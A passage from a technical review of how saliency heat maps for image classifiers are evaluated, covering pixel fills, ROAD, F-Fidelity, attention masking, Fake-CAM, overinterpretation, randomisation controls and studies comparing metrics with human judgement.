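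Retraining also changed the rankings much less. The correlation between rankings with and without retraining rose from 0.15 to 0.84 when the most important pixels were removed first, and from 0.09 to 0.94 when the least important were removed first. ROAD therefore skips retraining and tests the original classifier. Evaluating one saliency method took 33 seconds with ROAD and 3,903 seconds with ROAR.

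ROAD depends on neighbouring pixels being similar, so it works only for images, as *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) points out. Agreement between two rankings doesn't prove that either is right, because both could share a bias. Song and colleagues found that blurring the heat maps improved ROAD scores in 78 of 81 comparisons, slightly more often than it improved ROAR scores.

The way ROAD estimates pixels may explain part of this. Averaging neighbouring pixels largely restores the picture when the removed pixels are scattered, but recovers little detail when they form a solid block, so removing compact regions does more damage. When the test keeps the important pixels instead, scattered pixels may have the advantage, because averaging between them can restore a coarse version of the whole picture.

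Results from *What Pixels Are Enough?* are partly consistent with this. The paper ranked ten saliency methods on a vision transformer by how well the class probability held up when the network was given only the most important pixels, over a wide range of region sizes. Integrated gradients ranked eighth when the hidden pixels were filled with the average colour and first when they were filled with ROAD's estimates. Gradient × input went from ninth to third. Both methods tend to produce grainy maps. But SmoothGrad, which also uses gradients, came last with both fills, so graininess can't be the whole explanation.

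The paper explains the high ROAD scores differently. These two methods give negative values to pixels that count against the class, so those pixels are replaced first and the class's probability rises. But the same pixels are also replaced first when the average colour is used, so this doesn't explain why the ranking changed.

### Fine-tuning on random gaps

*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) needs less computation than ROAR because it fine-tunes the classifier only once. It fine-tunes a copy on pictures with randomly chosen pixels or patches missing, so that the copy can handle gaps. The gaps don't depend on any heat map, so they can't reveal the class, and the same copy works for all the saliency methods.

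The test then removes a random part of the highlighted region and measures how much accuracy falls. It never removes more than the fine-tuned copy has learned to handle. Let N be the number of pixels in the picture, s the number in the region, α the share of the region to remove, and β the largest share of the picture removed during fine-tuning. The test removes αs or βN pixels, whichever is smaller. For example, with 1,000 pixels, a region of 400, α = 50% and β = 10%, it removes 100 pixels instead of 200. A second version removes pixels from outside the region in the same way, and accuracy should stay nearly unchanged if the region is good.

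To check the scores, Zheng and colleagues needed heat maps whose correct order they knew, so they took maps from an established method and replaced increasing shares of them with noise, from none to all. A sound test should rank the maps with less noise higher. The table shows how well each test's ranking of Grad-CAM maps correlates with the correct order when the test removes important pixels. The signs are reversed from the paper, so 1 is the correct order and −1 is the exact opposite. "Partial removal" is F-Fidelity's predecessor, which removes a random part of the region but doesn't fine-tune the classifier.

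| Test | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Plain removal | −0.81 | 0.97 |
| ROAR | −0.99 | −0.63 |
| Partial removal | −0.20 | 1.00 |
| F-Fidelity | 0.60 | 1.00 |

On CIFAR-100, plain removal and ROAR ranked the maps almost backwards, usually scoring noisier heat maps above cleaner ones. F-Fidelity did best but still ranked some maps incorrectly. When the tests removed unimportant pixels instead, all four ranked the maps correctly on both datasets. This result is encouraging for SCG and similar scores, which also keep the important pixels, but telling a heat map from a noisier copy of itself is easier than choosing between two good saliency methods.

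F-Fidelity still tests a modified copy of the classifier, though fine-tuning probably changes it less than training from scratch. It also can't easily show whether a small region is sufficient, because testing 5% of a picture on its own would mean fine-tuning the copy on pictures with the other 95% removed.

### Removing patches inside a vision transformer

A vision transformer can leave pixels out without filling them in. It cuts the picture into small patches and passes information between them through "attention", weights that set how much each patch takes from every other patch. Attention masking suppresses the hidden patches, so the rest of the network receives nothing from them. This takes very little computation, but it works only on transformers and removes whole patches instead of single pixels. A network trained only on complete pictures may also give odd results when many patches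 are missing.

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* compares attention masking with three ordinary fills on breast MRI scans. It uses 1,022 scans of single breasts from a public challenge, labelled as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one, with 116 held out for testing. The network splits each scan into slices, processes them with a vision transformer and combines the results with a second transformer. It classified only 57% of the test scans correctly, though it did better at separating malignant cases from the rest.

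The comparison of fills covers five of the seven saliency methods the researchers tested, the ones that give a different map for each class. Three of these, Grad-SAM, gradient attention rollout and GMAR, combine attention with gradients for one class. The other two are Grad-CAM and its variant HiResCAM. The comparison leaves out last-layer attention and attention rollout, which use only the attention weights and so give the same map whatever the class.

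The black and white fills used values far outside the scans' range, while the "darkest value" fill used each scan's lowest value. The table shows the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better.

| Method | Black | Darkest value | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
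| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| GMAR | 0.355 | 0.376 | 0.369 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

When black replaces the hidden pixels, all the methods score between 0.346 and 0.358, and a random order scores 0.355. A network whose output didn't depend on the picture would average about 0.33 over the three classes, so the black patches seem to have made the classifier's predictions useless almost immediately, wherever they were placed. With attention masking, a random order scores 0.512 and the two best methods score 0.336, so the test can be used to distinguish good maps from uninformative ones.

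The paper attributes the poor separation to fixed-intensity fills in general, but its results show this clearly only for black. The best method beats a random order by 0.077 with white and by 0.153 with the darkest value from each scan, which is close to the 0.176 for attention masking. A fill within the normal range of the data may therefore work nearly as well when attention masking isn't available.

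Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout take the first two places with all four fills, although the paper also concludes that rankings depend strongly on the fill. Their order changes, but their confidence intervals overlap every time, so the study supports preferring these two methods to the others without showing which of them is better. The lower places are less certain, partly because the paper gives GMAR's score with attention masking as 0.412 in one table and about 0.445 in another.

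### Choosing a fill

The fill should suit the classifier's architecture. For a vision transformer, attention masking is the best first choice. For a convolutional network, blur and ROAD's estimated pixels take little compute and test the original classifier. They have different weaknesses. Blur keeps the coarse content of the whole picture, and ROAD's estimates depend on how the remaining pixels are spread. Cropping is a good alternative for a single compact object. ROAR is more useful for finding which pixels carry information about the class than for explaining a particular network.

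An analyst can check a fill before comparing heat maps. If the classifier often still recognises the base images, the fill leaves too much evidence. If it gives the same wrong class to many different base images, the fill probably adds evidence for that class. If hiding a few random pixels or patches sharply lowers accuracy, the altered pictures are too unfamiliar. It also helps to avoid a fill that one of the competing methods used to produce its masks, as SEAMS did with blur.

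These checks can rule out a bad fill, but they can't show that a fill that passes is neutral, so researchers should report results for at least two fills. If one saliency method ranks higher with both, the result is more convincing. If the ranking changes with the fill, as it did for integrated gradients, the comparison is undecided, and averaging the two scores would hide the disagreement.

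## How a poor highlight can score well, and the checks that expose it

Reporting results for two fills guards against one kind of error, but a heat map can still score well while revealing little about the classifier's decision. For example, it may highlight nearly the whole picture, or mark only one of several sufficient regions. Different checks catch these failures, and most need only a few extra runs of the classifier.

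### A map that highlights almost everything

Poppi and colleagues built a fake saliency method, Fake-CAM, to score well without explaining anything. For every picture and class, its map is 1 everywhere except the top-left pixel, which is 0, so multiplying a picture by the map changes only that pixel. The table compares Fake-CAM with real methods on VGG-16, using all 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures. The values are percentages, and the last column is a combined score explained below.

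| Method | Average Drop (lower is better) | Increase in Confidence (higher) | Insertion (higher) | Deletion (lower) | ADCC (higher) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake-CAM | 0.15 | 45.51 | 35.70 | 32.87 | 0.01 |
| Grad-CAM | 66.42 | 5.92 | 19.56 | 11.12 | 53.52 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 32.88 | 20.10 | 36.60 | 8.82 | 75.65 |
| Score-CAM | 26.13 | 24.75 | 47.00 | 9.52 | 81.66 |

Fake-CAM has almost no Average Drop because the classifier receives almost the original picture. Its Increase in Confidence is close to half because blacking out a corner pixel slightly raises or lowers the probability, and this measure counts every rise, however small. Fake-CAM beats the real methods on Average Drop for all six networks that Poppi and colleagues tested. They say it also beats them on Increase in Confidence for all six, but in their results Score-CAM scores higher on two.

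Fake-CAM beats Grad-CAM on insertion, but only on VGG-16. All its pixels but one are tied, so the order in which insertion restores them depends on how the software breaks ties. The deletion test exposes Fake-CAM on every network. On VGG-16, its deletion score is about three times Grad-CAM's.

SCG and CCG are also vulnerable. Suppose an analyst keeps everything that Fake-CAM highlights in the husky photograph, and the missing pixel lowers the probability from 0.900 to 0.899. With a base image at 0.10,

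SCG = (0.899 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.999.

The region covers 51,528 of the 51,529 pixels, so dividing by its share of the area changes almost nothing, and CCG is also 0.999. This is only the CCG score of the whole picture, but it would have been higher than the score for every setting of gradients and occlusion on Places365 with a black base image, since all of those averaged below 1.

Selvaraj and colleagues keep a fixed percentage of pixels, which protects SCG from Fake-CAM. At 25%, the software has to select a quarter of the picture from pixels that are nearly all tied. If it selects them at random, Fake-CAM becomes a random control and should get a low SCG. CCG is less well protected, because if the classifier gets the wrong answer from the scattered pixels, a single dilation spreads them over about 92% of the picture and brings the score back to about 1.

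### Repairing Average Drop

Poppi and colleagues' remedy is to combine Average Drop with two other measures. Complexity is the average value of the heat map, so a map that highlights less gets a lower and better value. Coherency measures whether the saliency method gives the same map again when it runs on the highlighted picture instead of the original. It is the correlation between the two maps, rescaled to between 0 and 1. With all three written as fractions, the combined score is their harmonic mean:

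ADCC = 3 / (1/Coherency + 1/(1 − Complexity) + 1/(1 − Average Drop)).

ADCC is a harmonic mean, so it is low if any one of its parts is low. Fake-CAM has perfect Coherency and almost no drop, but its 1 − Complexity is about 0.00002, which brings its ADCC down to 0.01%. For Grad-CAM on VGG-16, the three parts are 0.69, 0.84 and 0.34, which gives an ADCC of about 0.53.

ADCC also has a weakness, because its Coherency term rewards maps that don't depend on the picture. A fixed box covering the middle quarter of every picture would have a Coherency of 1 and a Complexity of 0.25. If its Average Drop were 40% (an invented figure), its ADCC would be 0.75, well above Grad-CAM's on VGG-16.

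*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* presents a simpler way to score well, using a trivial map that is 0.5 everywhere except for one pixel at 0 and another at 1. The map dims the whole picture evenly, which lowers many classifiers' confidence only slightly. Its Complexity is 0.5 and its Coherency is 1, so with an Average Drop of 10% its ADCC would be 0.73. On 1,000 ImageNet pictures and four networks, this map's Average Drop and ADCC were comparable to those of real saliency methods.

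The paper therefore replaces Average Drop with a score based on ROAD, the test that estimates missing pixels from their neighbours. This score is the class probability after removing the least important pixels minus the probability after removing the most important ones, averaged over four amounts of removal. A map that doesn't rank the pixels usefully should score about 0, which brings the harmonic mean down to about 0. The new harmonic mean, called ARCC, was low for all the trivial maps tested. It also responds to the values in the map, whereas ROAD alone depends only on their order. Raising one Grad-CAM++ map to the power of 1/8 turned a compact highlight into a broad glow without changing the order of the pixels. ROAD stayed at 0.71, but ARCC fell from 0.83 to 0.63.

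Average Gain, another correction, gives Fake-CAM almost no credit for its tiny rises in confidence. *Making the Classification Explanation Faithful to the Confidence Score* argues that Average Drop and Increase in Confidence both favour maps that show only the evidence for a class. A map that also includes evidence against the class should bring the probability back to its original value, not above it, so the paper measures the absolute difference from the original probability. This measure is sensible for an explanation of the exact probability, but Fake-CAM would score almost perfectly on it, so it needs a separate penalty for the size of the highlighted region.

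These repairs haven't displaced the older scores, which *JAFAR* reports alongside ADCC.

### Pixels that convince the classifier but not people

A penalty for size encourages the opposite extreme, a region so small that nobody can tell what it shows. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, looked for such regions in CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 pixel pictures. They replaced each picture's pixels with the average colour one at a time, always choosing the pixel whose replacement lowered the network's confidence least, until only 5%, or about 51 pixels, were left.

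The table's first three columns of results show how accurately ordinary networks classified the full test pictures, the selected pixels, and a random 5% of pixels. The last column shows the accuracy of new networks that Carter and colleagues trained and tested only on selected pixels.

| Network | Complete pictures | Selected 5% | Random 5% | New network, selected 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 10.0% | 92.5% |
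| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 94.8% | 10.1% | 95.0% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 93.3% | 10.0% | 92.6% |

The ordinary networks were as accurate on the selected pixels as on the complete pictures, and on average slightly more confident. Four people who classified 100 of these sparse pictures were right 19.2% of the time, while people are right about 94% of the time on complete CIFAR-10 pictures. Carter and colleagues call it overinterpretation when a classifier confidently assigns a class based on a region with no meaningful content.

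These regions would score very well on the 2018 metrics. A region that covers 5% of the picture and restores all the classifier's confidence would have an SCG of about 1 and a CCG of about 20, while the highest average CCG in the 2018 study was 3.30.

The effect also occurs in larger pictures. On ImageNet, Inception v3 needed an average of only 9% of the pixels to be at least 90% confident. Many of those pixels lay near the edges of the picture. In a picture of a pizza, they mostly showed the outline of the plate and the table, and in one of a traffic light, they showed sky.

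Whether such a high score is a fault of the metric depends on how the analyst interprets it. SCG measures whether the region restores the classifier's confidence, and here it does. Random pixels don't restore it, so the networks aren't confident about just any sparse picture. Carter and colleagues conclude that the selected pixels contain real statistical patterns, because new networks trained on them can classify unseen test pictures. On this view, a saliency method that highlights meaningless pixels correctly reveals a defect in the classifier, which a method that highlights something sensible may obscure.

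The selected pixels rarely work for another network that has already been trained. One ResNet18 classified its own selected pixels with 94.8% accuracy, but a second ResNet18, trained on the same data from a different random start, reached only 25.8% on them. If the pixels showed a pattern that any good classifier relies on, the second network should have done much better. There are more than 10⁸⁶ ways to choose 51 pixels from 1,024, so a search guided by one network has many chances to find combinations that exploit that network's quirks.

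The new networks may also have learned from the positions of the kept pixels. The search used the original network's predicted class to choose these pixels, so their positions may encode that class, just as the shape of a mask can. Using the predicted class instead of the true one keeps the correct answer from leaking into misclassified pictures, but the positions could still reveal the predicted class. Training another network on the positions alone, without the colours, would show how much of the accuracy comes from them.

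The safest reading is that the classifier does give this answer for these pixels with this fill, but may not rely on them when it is given the complete picture. Still, there is some evidence that the small regions matter in practice. They were consistently smaller for misclassified pictures than for correctly classified ones, even though the networks were less confident about the misclassified pictures and so should have needed more pixels. Randomly dropping a fifth of the input pixels during training and testing made the sufficient regions larger and raised ResNet20's accuracy on corrupted pictures from 69.4% to 75.5%.

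An analyst can check for this by scoring the same region with a second fill and on a second trained copy of the network. If the score stays high with both, the region probably contains evidence that other networks could use too. If the score drops sharply, the region may still be sufficient for the original network, but only under particular test conditions. Building the region from connected patches instead of single pixels also gives a search much less freedom in choosing which pixels to include.

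### One picture can have several sufficient regions

Even a region that shows something recognisable may be only one of several that would be enough for the classifier. *One Explanation is Not Enough* (Shitole, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a goldfinch photograph. A VGG network can recognise the bird with high confidence from any one of three different parts of the image, but the heat maps from two ordinary saliency methods give little sign of this.

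They looked for such regions in the 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures, dividing each picture into 49 patches. They called a region a minimal sufficient explanation if it kept at least 90% of the original class probability and no smaller part of it did. Trying every combination of patches would take too long, so they used beam search, which starts from several promising patches, adds one patch at a time to each, and keeps only the combinations with the highest probability.

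About 80% of the pictures had a sufficient region of ten patches or fewer, which is 20% of the area. Grad-CAM's top ten patches were sufficient in only about 50% of the pictures. A heat map can therefore score poorly at 20% even when a sufficient region of that size exists.

It is less clear how many sufficient regions a typical picture has. With the widest search, Shitole and colleagues report that 79% of pictures had just one when regions couldn't overlap, and 18% had two to four. When two regions could share one patch, 59% had one and 31% had two to five. But they also give a mean of 1.87 regions without overlap and say two was the most common number, which can't be right if 79% had only one. Even the percentages, which are the more cautious figures, imply that thousands of ImageNet pictures have at least two separate sufficient regions. The true numbers may be higher, because the search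 was not exhaustive.

A high SCG shows that a region is enough for the classification, but not that the classifier depended on it. Suppose the husky's face has an SCG of 0.95. If everything except the face also scores 0.90, the classifier doesn't need the face, because the rest of the picture contains enough evidence. If everything except the face scores only 0.10, the face is close to both sufficient and necessary. This check takes one more run of the classifier, with the region removed and its surroundings kept.

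When both parts score highly, there may be no single correct region. The classifier may combine evidence from the face and the body, even though either would be enough alone. In that case, a map that marks only the face is incomplete but not wrong. Shitole and colleagues show several sufficient regions in one diagram, along with how far the classifier's confidence falls when any one patch is missing.

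### Whether the scores rank methods consistently

The checks so far concern individual heat maps. Tomsett and colleagues asked whether the metrics themselves are reliable, meaning that they give consistent results. A metric must be reliable before we can trust it, though a reliable metric can still measure the wrong thing.

They compared four saliency methods on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures, using one convolutional network that classified CIFAR-10 pictures with 86% accuracy. The methods were plain gradients; gradient × input; deep Taylor decomposition, which passes the class score back through the network; and SHAP, which uses a formula from game theory to divide the score among the pixels. An edge detector served as a control. They used the metric from Samek and colleagues, but replaced one pixel at a time for 100 steps, either with the average colour or with random colours.

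Removing the most important pixels first gave a ranking that depended on the fill. Gradient × input ranked highest with the average colour, and SHAP ranked highest with random colours. Removing the least important pixels first gave the same ranking with both fills, and it was almost the reverse of the earlier order. The edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition did best, and gradient × input came last.

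Tomsett and colleagues suggest two reasons for the reversal. First, edge-like maps give low values to large areas of even colour, and replacing those areas with an average colour destroys little information. Second, gradient × input and SHAP rank evidence against the class lowest, so this test removes it first. Removing that evidence could hardly raise the network's confidence on 59% of the pictures, because it was already over 99%. On the 1,600 pictures with a confidence of 0.8 or less, both methods did better than random order.

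This matters for SCG because keeping the top pixels and replacing the rest is the same as removing the least important pixels first. Tomsett and colleagues removed only about a tenth of each picture, while SCG removes at least three quarters, so the edge detector might not do as well on SCG. But it did best in the version of their test closest to SCG, which is a good reason to include it in any comparison.

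They also measured whether a metric ranks the methods in the same order from one picture to the next. Their statistic, Krippendorff's alpha, is

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance).

An α of 1 means that the ranking is the same for every picture, and 0 means that the rankings agree no more than random ones would. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value in the study was 0.48, for replacing the 100 most important pixels with the average colour. Without the edge detector, it was only 0.37. The edge detector raises α because it ranks last for nearly every picture in this version of the test, so part of the agreement is about a map that nobody would use. With random colours, α was 0.22 with the edge detector and 0.13 without it.

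Even with a low α, it was still clear which method did better overall on this network, because the averages over 10,000 pictures had very narrow confidence intervals. But someone explaining a single decision can't assume that the method with the best average gives the best map for that picture. Tomsett and colleagues stress that they tested one network on one task, and they present their results as proof that metrics can be unreliable, not that they always are.

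Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, got better results with a different kind of test. They arrange four pictures in a two-by-two mosaic, two of the class being explained and two of other classes. If the network can tell the classes apart, the positive values in a "cat" map should fall on the cats. The map's precision is the share of its positive values that fall there. A map with 60 units on the cats and 20 elsewhere has a precision of 0.75, while an even map like Fake-CAM gets about 0.5. The test hides no pixels, so it doesn't need a fill.

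The precision rankings for ResNet50 had an α of up to 0.88 on mosaics of cats and sports cars, and up to 0.71 on 10,000 mosaics from all ImageNet classes. For VGG11, α stayed below 0.6 on every dataset, so the metric passed the usual threshold with ResNet50 but not with VGG11. These values aren't directly comparable with Tomsett and colleagues' results, because α also depends on which saliency methods are compared. Including one that is obviously worse raises α, as happened with the edge detector.

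Metrics can also disagree with each other even when results agree across pictures. Fresz and colleagues defined six further scores, some of which use the negative values in a map. Specificity, for example, takes the negative values and the misplaced positive values together and measures what share comes from negative values correctly placed on other classes' pictures. The scores usually ranked the methods differently, and no method did well on all of them. Fresz and colleagues also cite an earlier benchmark of saliency metrics that was inconclusive because some of the metrics contradicted each other.

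The mosaic test also has weaknesses. A map that marked a single pixel on one of the cats would have perfect precision. If a network recognises cats by the sofas they usually sit on, a map that marks the sofas also scores well, because the sofas are in the cat pictures. And when the classes look alike, as with two Swiss mountain dog breeds that the researchers tried, a low score may be due to the network rather than the map.

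### Planting a cue and scrambling the network

Consistent metrics can still be wrong, and the most direct way to find out is to test them on pictures where researchers control the evidence. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* placed circles, squares and triangles, either filled or outlined, on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books. Since all six classes used the same range of backgrounds, the background couldn't help identify the shape. The networks reached about 99% accuracy on new backgrounds, so they must have relied on the shapes.

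The researchers ran ten saliency methods on four networks and measured how closely each map matched the true outline of the shape. They then checked which metrics gave higher scores to closer matches. ARCC did this best, and Average Drop did it worst. On FunnyBirds, a set of artificial birds with removable parts, Average Drop again came last, while ARCC and ROAD did about equally well.

The result for Average Drop is convincing because it comes from two datasets. ARCC's lead on the shapes is weaker evidence. Many of the shapes are small, and ARCC penalizes highlighting too much, which gives it an advantage it might not have on pictures filled by one object. The true outline also only approximates what the network uses, since a single corner is enough to tell a square from a circle.

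An analyst can use the same idea to test SCG before applying it to real heat maps. One way is to train a network on pictures in which only a small added symbol identifies the class. Each class has its own symbol, placed at a random position in each picture. The region containing the symbol should then have an SCG close to 1, and a region of the same shape elsewhere should score close to 0. If the symbol scores poorly, the problem is in the fill or the metric, because the test doesn't involve a saliency method. Testing whether a saliency method finds the symbol makes sense only after this check.

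The opposite approach is to destroy what the network has learned. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues use a test, introduced by Adebayo and colleagues in 2018, that replaces the trained weights with random ones layer by layer, starting with the layers that produce the class scores. The heat map should change along with the weights. If it doesn't, it can't be explaining what the network learned.

Eigen-CAM largely fails this test. It finds the strongest common pattern in the network's internal feature maps without using the class score. Its maps barely changed when Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues randomised the final layers, and they consider such maps unsuitable for explaining why a network chose one class over another. In a picture with one prominent object, however, Eigen-CAM may well mark that object, and the region could then get a high SCG. The score would correctly measure sufficiency, but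 the map would have looked the same for any class.

To combine scoring with randomisation, the analyst makes a heat map with the randomised network and scores its top pixels on the original network. If they restore nearly as much confidence as the top pixels from the original network's map, the score mostly reflects what is prominent in the picture rather than what the network learned.

### Controls for an actual comparison

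The table lists the controls that a comparison of saliency methods should include. Compared regions should cover equal shares of the picture, except in the check that keeps everything outside the highlighted region.

| Control | How to run it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Random region | Score scattered random pixels, and the highlighted outline moved elsewhere | The random region restores nearly as much confidence |
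| Central box | Score a box in the middle of the picture | The box does as well, perhaps because most objects are in the middle |
| Edge detector | Keep the pixels with the strongest edges | Edges do as well without using the network |
| Randomised network | Make the map with random weights, then score it on the original network | The score hardly falls |
| Rest of the picture | Hide the region and keep everything else | The classifier still recognises the class, so it doesn't need the region |
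| Planted cue | Train a network on pictures with a known cue and score the cue's region | The cue scores poorly, or another region scores well |

All of these controls except the planted cue take little compute. SCG needs three classifier runs for one heat map. The first five rows add six regions, for a total of nine runs with one fill or 17 with two. The planted cue requires training another network, but only once for each type of network and fill.

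A saliency method that works should beat the controls on average, but it doesn't have to beat every control on every picture. A central box, for example, should score well when the object is in the middle. The method should beat the controls by a clear margin on pictures where they have no such advantage, such as those with the object near an edge.

The results should also show how much the scores vary between pictures, because a method can have a higher average by being slightly better on most pictures or far better on a few. Tomsett and colleagues criticize earlier studies for reporting only averages, although the scores for individual pictures varied widely. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues set a good example. They chose their method's settings on separate pictures, compared all the methods on identical ones, and reported medians with the range of the middle half of the scores for their most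 skewed measures. For each comparison, they also gave the share of pictures on which their method did better.

The analyst should count each method's failures against it and report them separately. The analyst should leave out only pictures on which the fill barely lowers the classifier's confidence, and should choose them before looking at any heat map.

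## Whether the scores agree with human judgement

According to Selvaraj and colleagues, SCG and CCG "correlate well with prior subjective comparisons" but don't need human studies. If so, researchers could avoid the slow work of recruiting people. But ratings, object outlines and prediction tasks often rank different maps highest, so no score could agree with all of them.

### The ordering behind the 2018 claim

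The 2018 study did not collect human ratings or calculate a correlation between its scores and human judgement. Its only evidence of agreement is that SCG and CCG both rank C-MWP above gradients, and Selvaraj and colleagues say that Zhang and colleagues reached the same conclusion through "subjective human evaluation".

Zhang and colleagues used the pointing game, which relies on existing object annotations, instead of asking people to rate the maps. The table shows how often each method scored a hit.

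| Network | VOC07, C-MWP | VOC07, gradients | COCO, C-MWP | COCO, gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-S | 78.7% | 78.6% | 43.0% | 38.7% |
| VGG-16 | 80.0% | 76.0% | 49.6% | 37.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 85.1% | 79.3% | 53.8% | 42.6% |

C-MWP scores higher in all six comparisons. Of the three networks, CNN-S is the closest to those in the 2018 study because it is an improved AlexNet. On CNN-S, the two methods practically tie on VOC07, and C-MWP leads by about four points on COCO.

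Selvaraj and colleagues describe the result as better localisation of objects. Zhang and colleagues also tested localisation, by turning each map into a box around the main object in an ImageNet picture. Gradients had an error rate of 41.6%, against 57.0% for C-MWP. Zhang and colleagues explain that C-MWP usually highlights only the most distinctive part of an object, while this test favours maps that cover all of it. The ranking of the two methods in their paper therefore depends on the test.

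The evidence also doesn't cover occlusion, which Zhang and colleagues didn't include. Only the order of two methods in the 2018 ranking has any outside support, and two methods would come out in the same order half the time by chance. Zhang and colleagues also tested pictures of objects, while Selvaraj and colleagues tested pictures of scenes.

Selvaraj and colleagues warn that their scores won't always match subjective results, because people may not know which pixels the classifier uses. The warning is sensible, but it weakens their own claim, because a match is only weak evidence for the scores if a mismatch wouldn't count against them.

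Samuel, Kamakshi and colleagues (2021) later collected some human data on these two methods in *Evaluation of Saliency-based Explainability Methods*. They ran three surveys, with about 20 to 25 responses each, among people who knew something about machine learning but had no experience with explanation methods. The surveys covered nine methods, including gradients and contrastive excitation backprop, which produces C-MWP maps.

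| What participants did | C-MWP | Gradients | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the true class's map out of four | 35.8% | 31.7% | Grad-CAM, 43.9% |
| Rated whether the maps justified a misclassification (1 to 5) | 3.15 | 3.26 | GradientSHAP, 3.38 |
| Rated whether maps for one bird species marked similar parts (1 to 5) | 3.92 | 3.79 | FullGrad, 4.51 |

C-MWP scored higher than gradients in two surveys and lower in the other. The gaps are small, and individual ratings had standard deviations of about 1, so these surveys don't show which method people prefer. The Grad-CAM results are more informative. Grad-CAM came first when people had to pick out the right map but last of nine methods on consistency, so a score that matched one of these human rankings would contradict the other.

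### Checking information curves against pictures and outlines

Kapishnikov and colleagues also checked their information curves by eye, again without recruiting participants. They printed example maps and judged that the better-scoring methods looked better, but they had invented one of the methods shown.

Their other check used ImageNet pictures in which people had outlined the objects. For five methods, they measured how well the map's values separated the object from the background, using the area under a curve (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). XRAI scored 0.836 and Grad-CAM 0.742. Integrated gradients scored 0.729 with black and white baselines, 0.710 with a black baseline and 0.709 with four random baselines.

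Kapishnikov and colleagues say the outlines and the information curves rank the methods similarly, which is roughly right. XRAI and Grad-CAM take the top two places in both, although Grad-CAM comes first on one of the four curves. Integrated gradients with random baselines comes last on the outlines but clearly beats the version with a black baseline on every curve. The rank correlation between the outline scores and the four curves is between 0.6 and 0.9. However, a random order of only five methods would reach 0.6 about one time in six, and three of the five are versions of the same method.

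The outlines also favour XRAI because the edges of its segments tend to follow the edges of objects, regardless of the classifier.

Kapishnikov and colleagues conclude that the curves can replace a test against human-drawn object outlines when no outlines are available. This is odd to want, since a score that always agreed with object outlines would miss the snow around a polar bear, even if the classifier relied on it.

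### What people reward when they rate a map

The 2018 scores were meant to replace human ratings. In *Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations*, Mohseni, Block and Ragan (2021) directly tested what such ratings respond to. They had ten people per picture mark the areas most representative of the object, then combined the marks into a graded mask that gives more weight to areas chosen more often. For living things, people tended to choose the face. The researchers also made a plain outline of each object, which gives all its pixels equal weight.

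Next, 200 other people rated Grad-CAM maps for pictures of cats and dogs on a scale from 1 to 10. The researchers compared these ratings with how closely each map matched the two masks. The correlation was 0.428 for the graded mask and 0.268 for the plain outline, so the masks account for about 18% and about 7% of the variation in ratings, respectively. Since marks made by people are a poor guide to how other people will rate a map, a score from the classifier is unlikely to do much better.

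Part of the reason is that raters have habits that the masks don't capture. Mohseni and colleagues found that people judged the blocky maps from LIME differently from the smooth ones from Grad-CAM, and the maps' match to the masks didn't explain the difference. People were also fairly tolerant of maps that included background but critical of maps that missed part of the object. This second habit can make ratings disagree with CCG. If the classifier needs only the husky's face, a map that highlights just the face may get an excellent CCG but a lower rating for leaving out the body. Raters weren't always this critical, though. Some maps highlighted just one of several animals and matched the masks badly, yet nobody rated any map below 3.

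Mohseni and colleagues didn't calculate any score that uses the classifier. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, 65 students rated gradient maps that the researchers also tested with ROAD, which does use the classifier. The maps came from three versions of each network: one with ordinary training, one with adversarial training (which uses pictures altered to fool the network), and one with adversarial training plus a filter that smooths the network's internal feature maps. The pictures came from CIFAR-10 and from FMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing.

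| Network | "Sufficient information" (1 to 5) | Trust (1 to 5) | ROAD, FMNIST (higher is better) | ROAD, CIFAR-10 (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.08 | 2.02 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Adversarial | 2.99 | 3.08 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Adversarial, smoothed | 3.33 | 3.14 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

The ratings rise by more than half from the ordinary network to the smoothed one, while the ROAD scores hardly change. On FMNIST, adversarial training lowers the ROAD score slightly. The look of the maps changed a great deal. Students often called those from ordinary networks "too noisy" and praised the smoothed ones for their clarity, so they were probably rating the maps on how tidy they looked. The comparison shows that ratings can improve greatly with almost no change in measured faithfulness. It can't show that ratings and ROAD are unrelated in general, because it covers only three training methods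 and each map explains a different network.

*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) suggests that agreement between metrics and human ratings also depends on the dataset, although it studies a different kind of explanation. Counterfactual explanations describe how an input would have to change for the model to give a different answer. The paper compares seven automatic metrics with people's ratings of such explanations on several datasets. On one dataset, metrics such as sparsity and proximity had moderate to strong negative correlations with satisfaction. On another, diversity, completeness and a "trust score" had positive correlations of 0.37 to 0.52 with several of the ratings. A third showed no consistent pattern.

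### Whether a map helps people judge the classifier

Ratings record an opinion about a map, whereas a task shows whether the map did the person any good. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, gave 320 members of the public such a task. Each person saw a picture, the label that a ResNet-34 had given it and the network's confidence, and had to decide whether the label was right. Some people saw nothing else. The others also saw one of four aids:

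- a Grad-CAM map;
- a map from extremal perturbation, which searches for the fixed share of pixels that gives the class its highest probability;
- a map from a program that finds the most eye-catching object and never consults the classifier;
- the three most similar training pictures with the same label.

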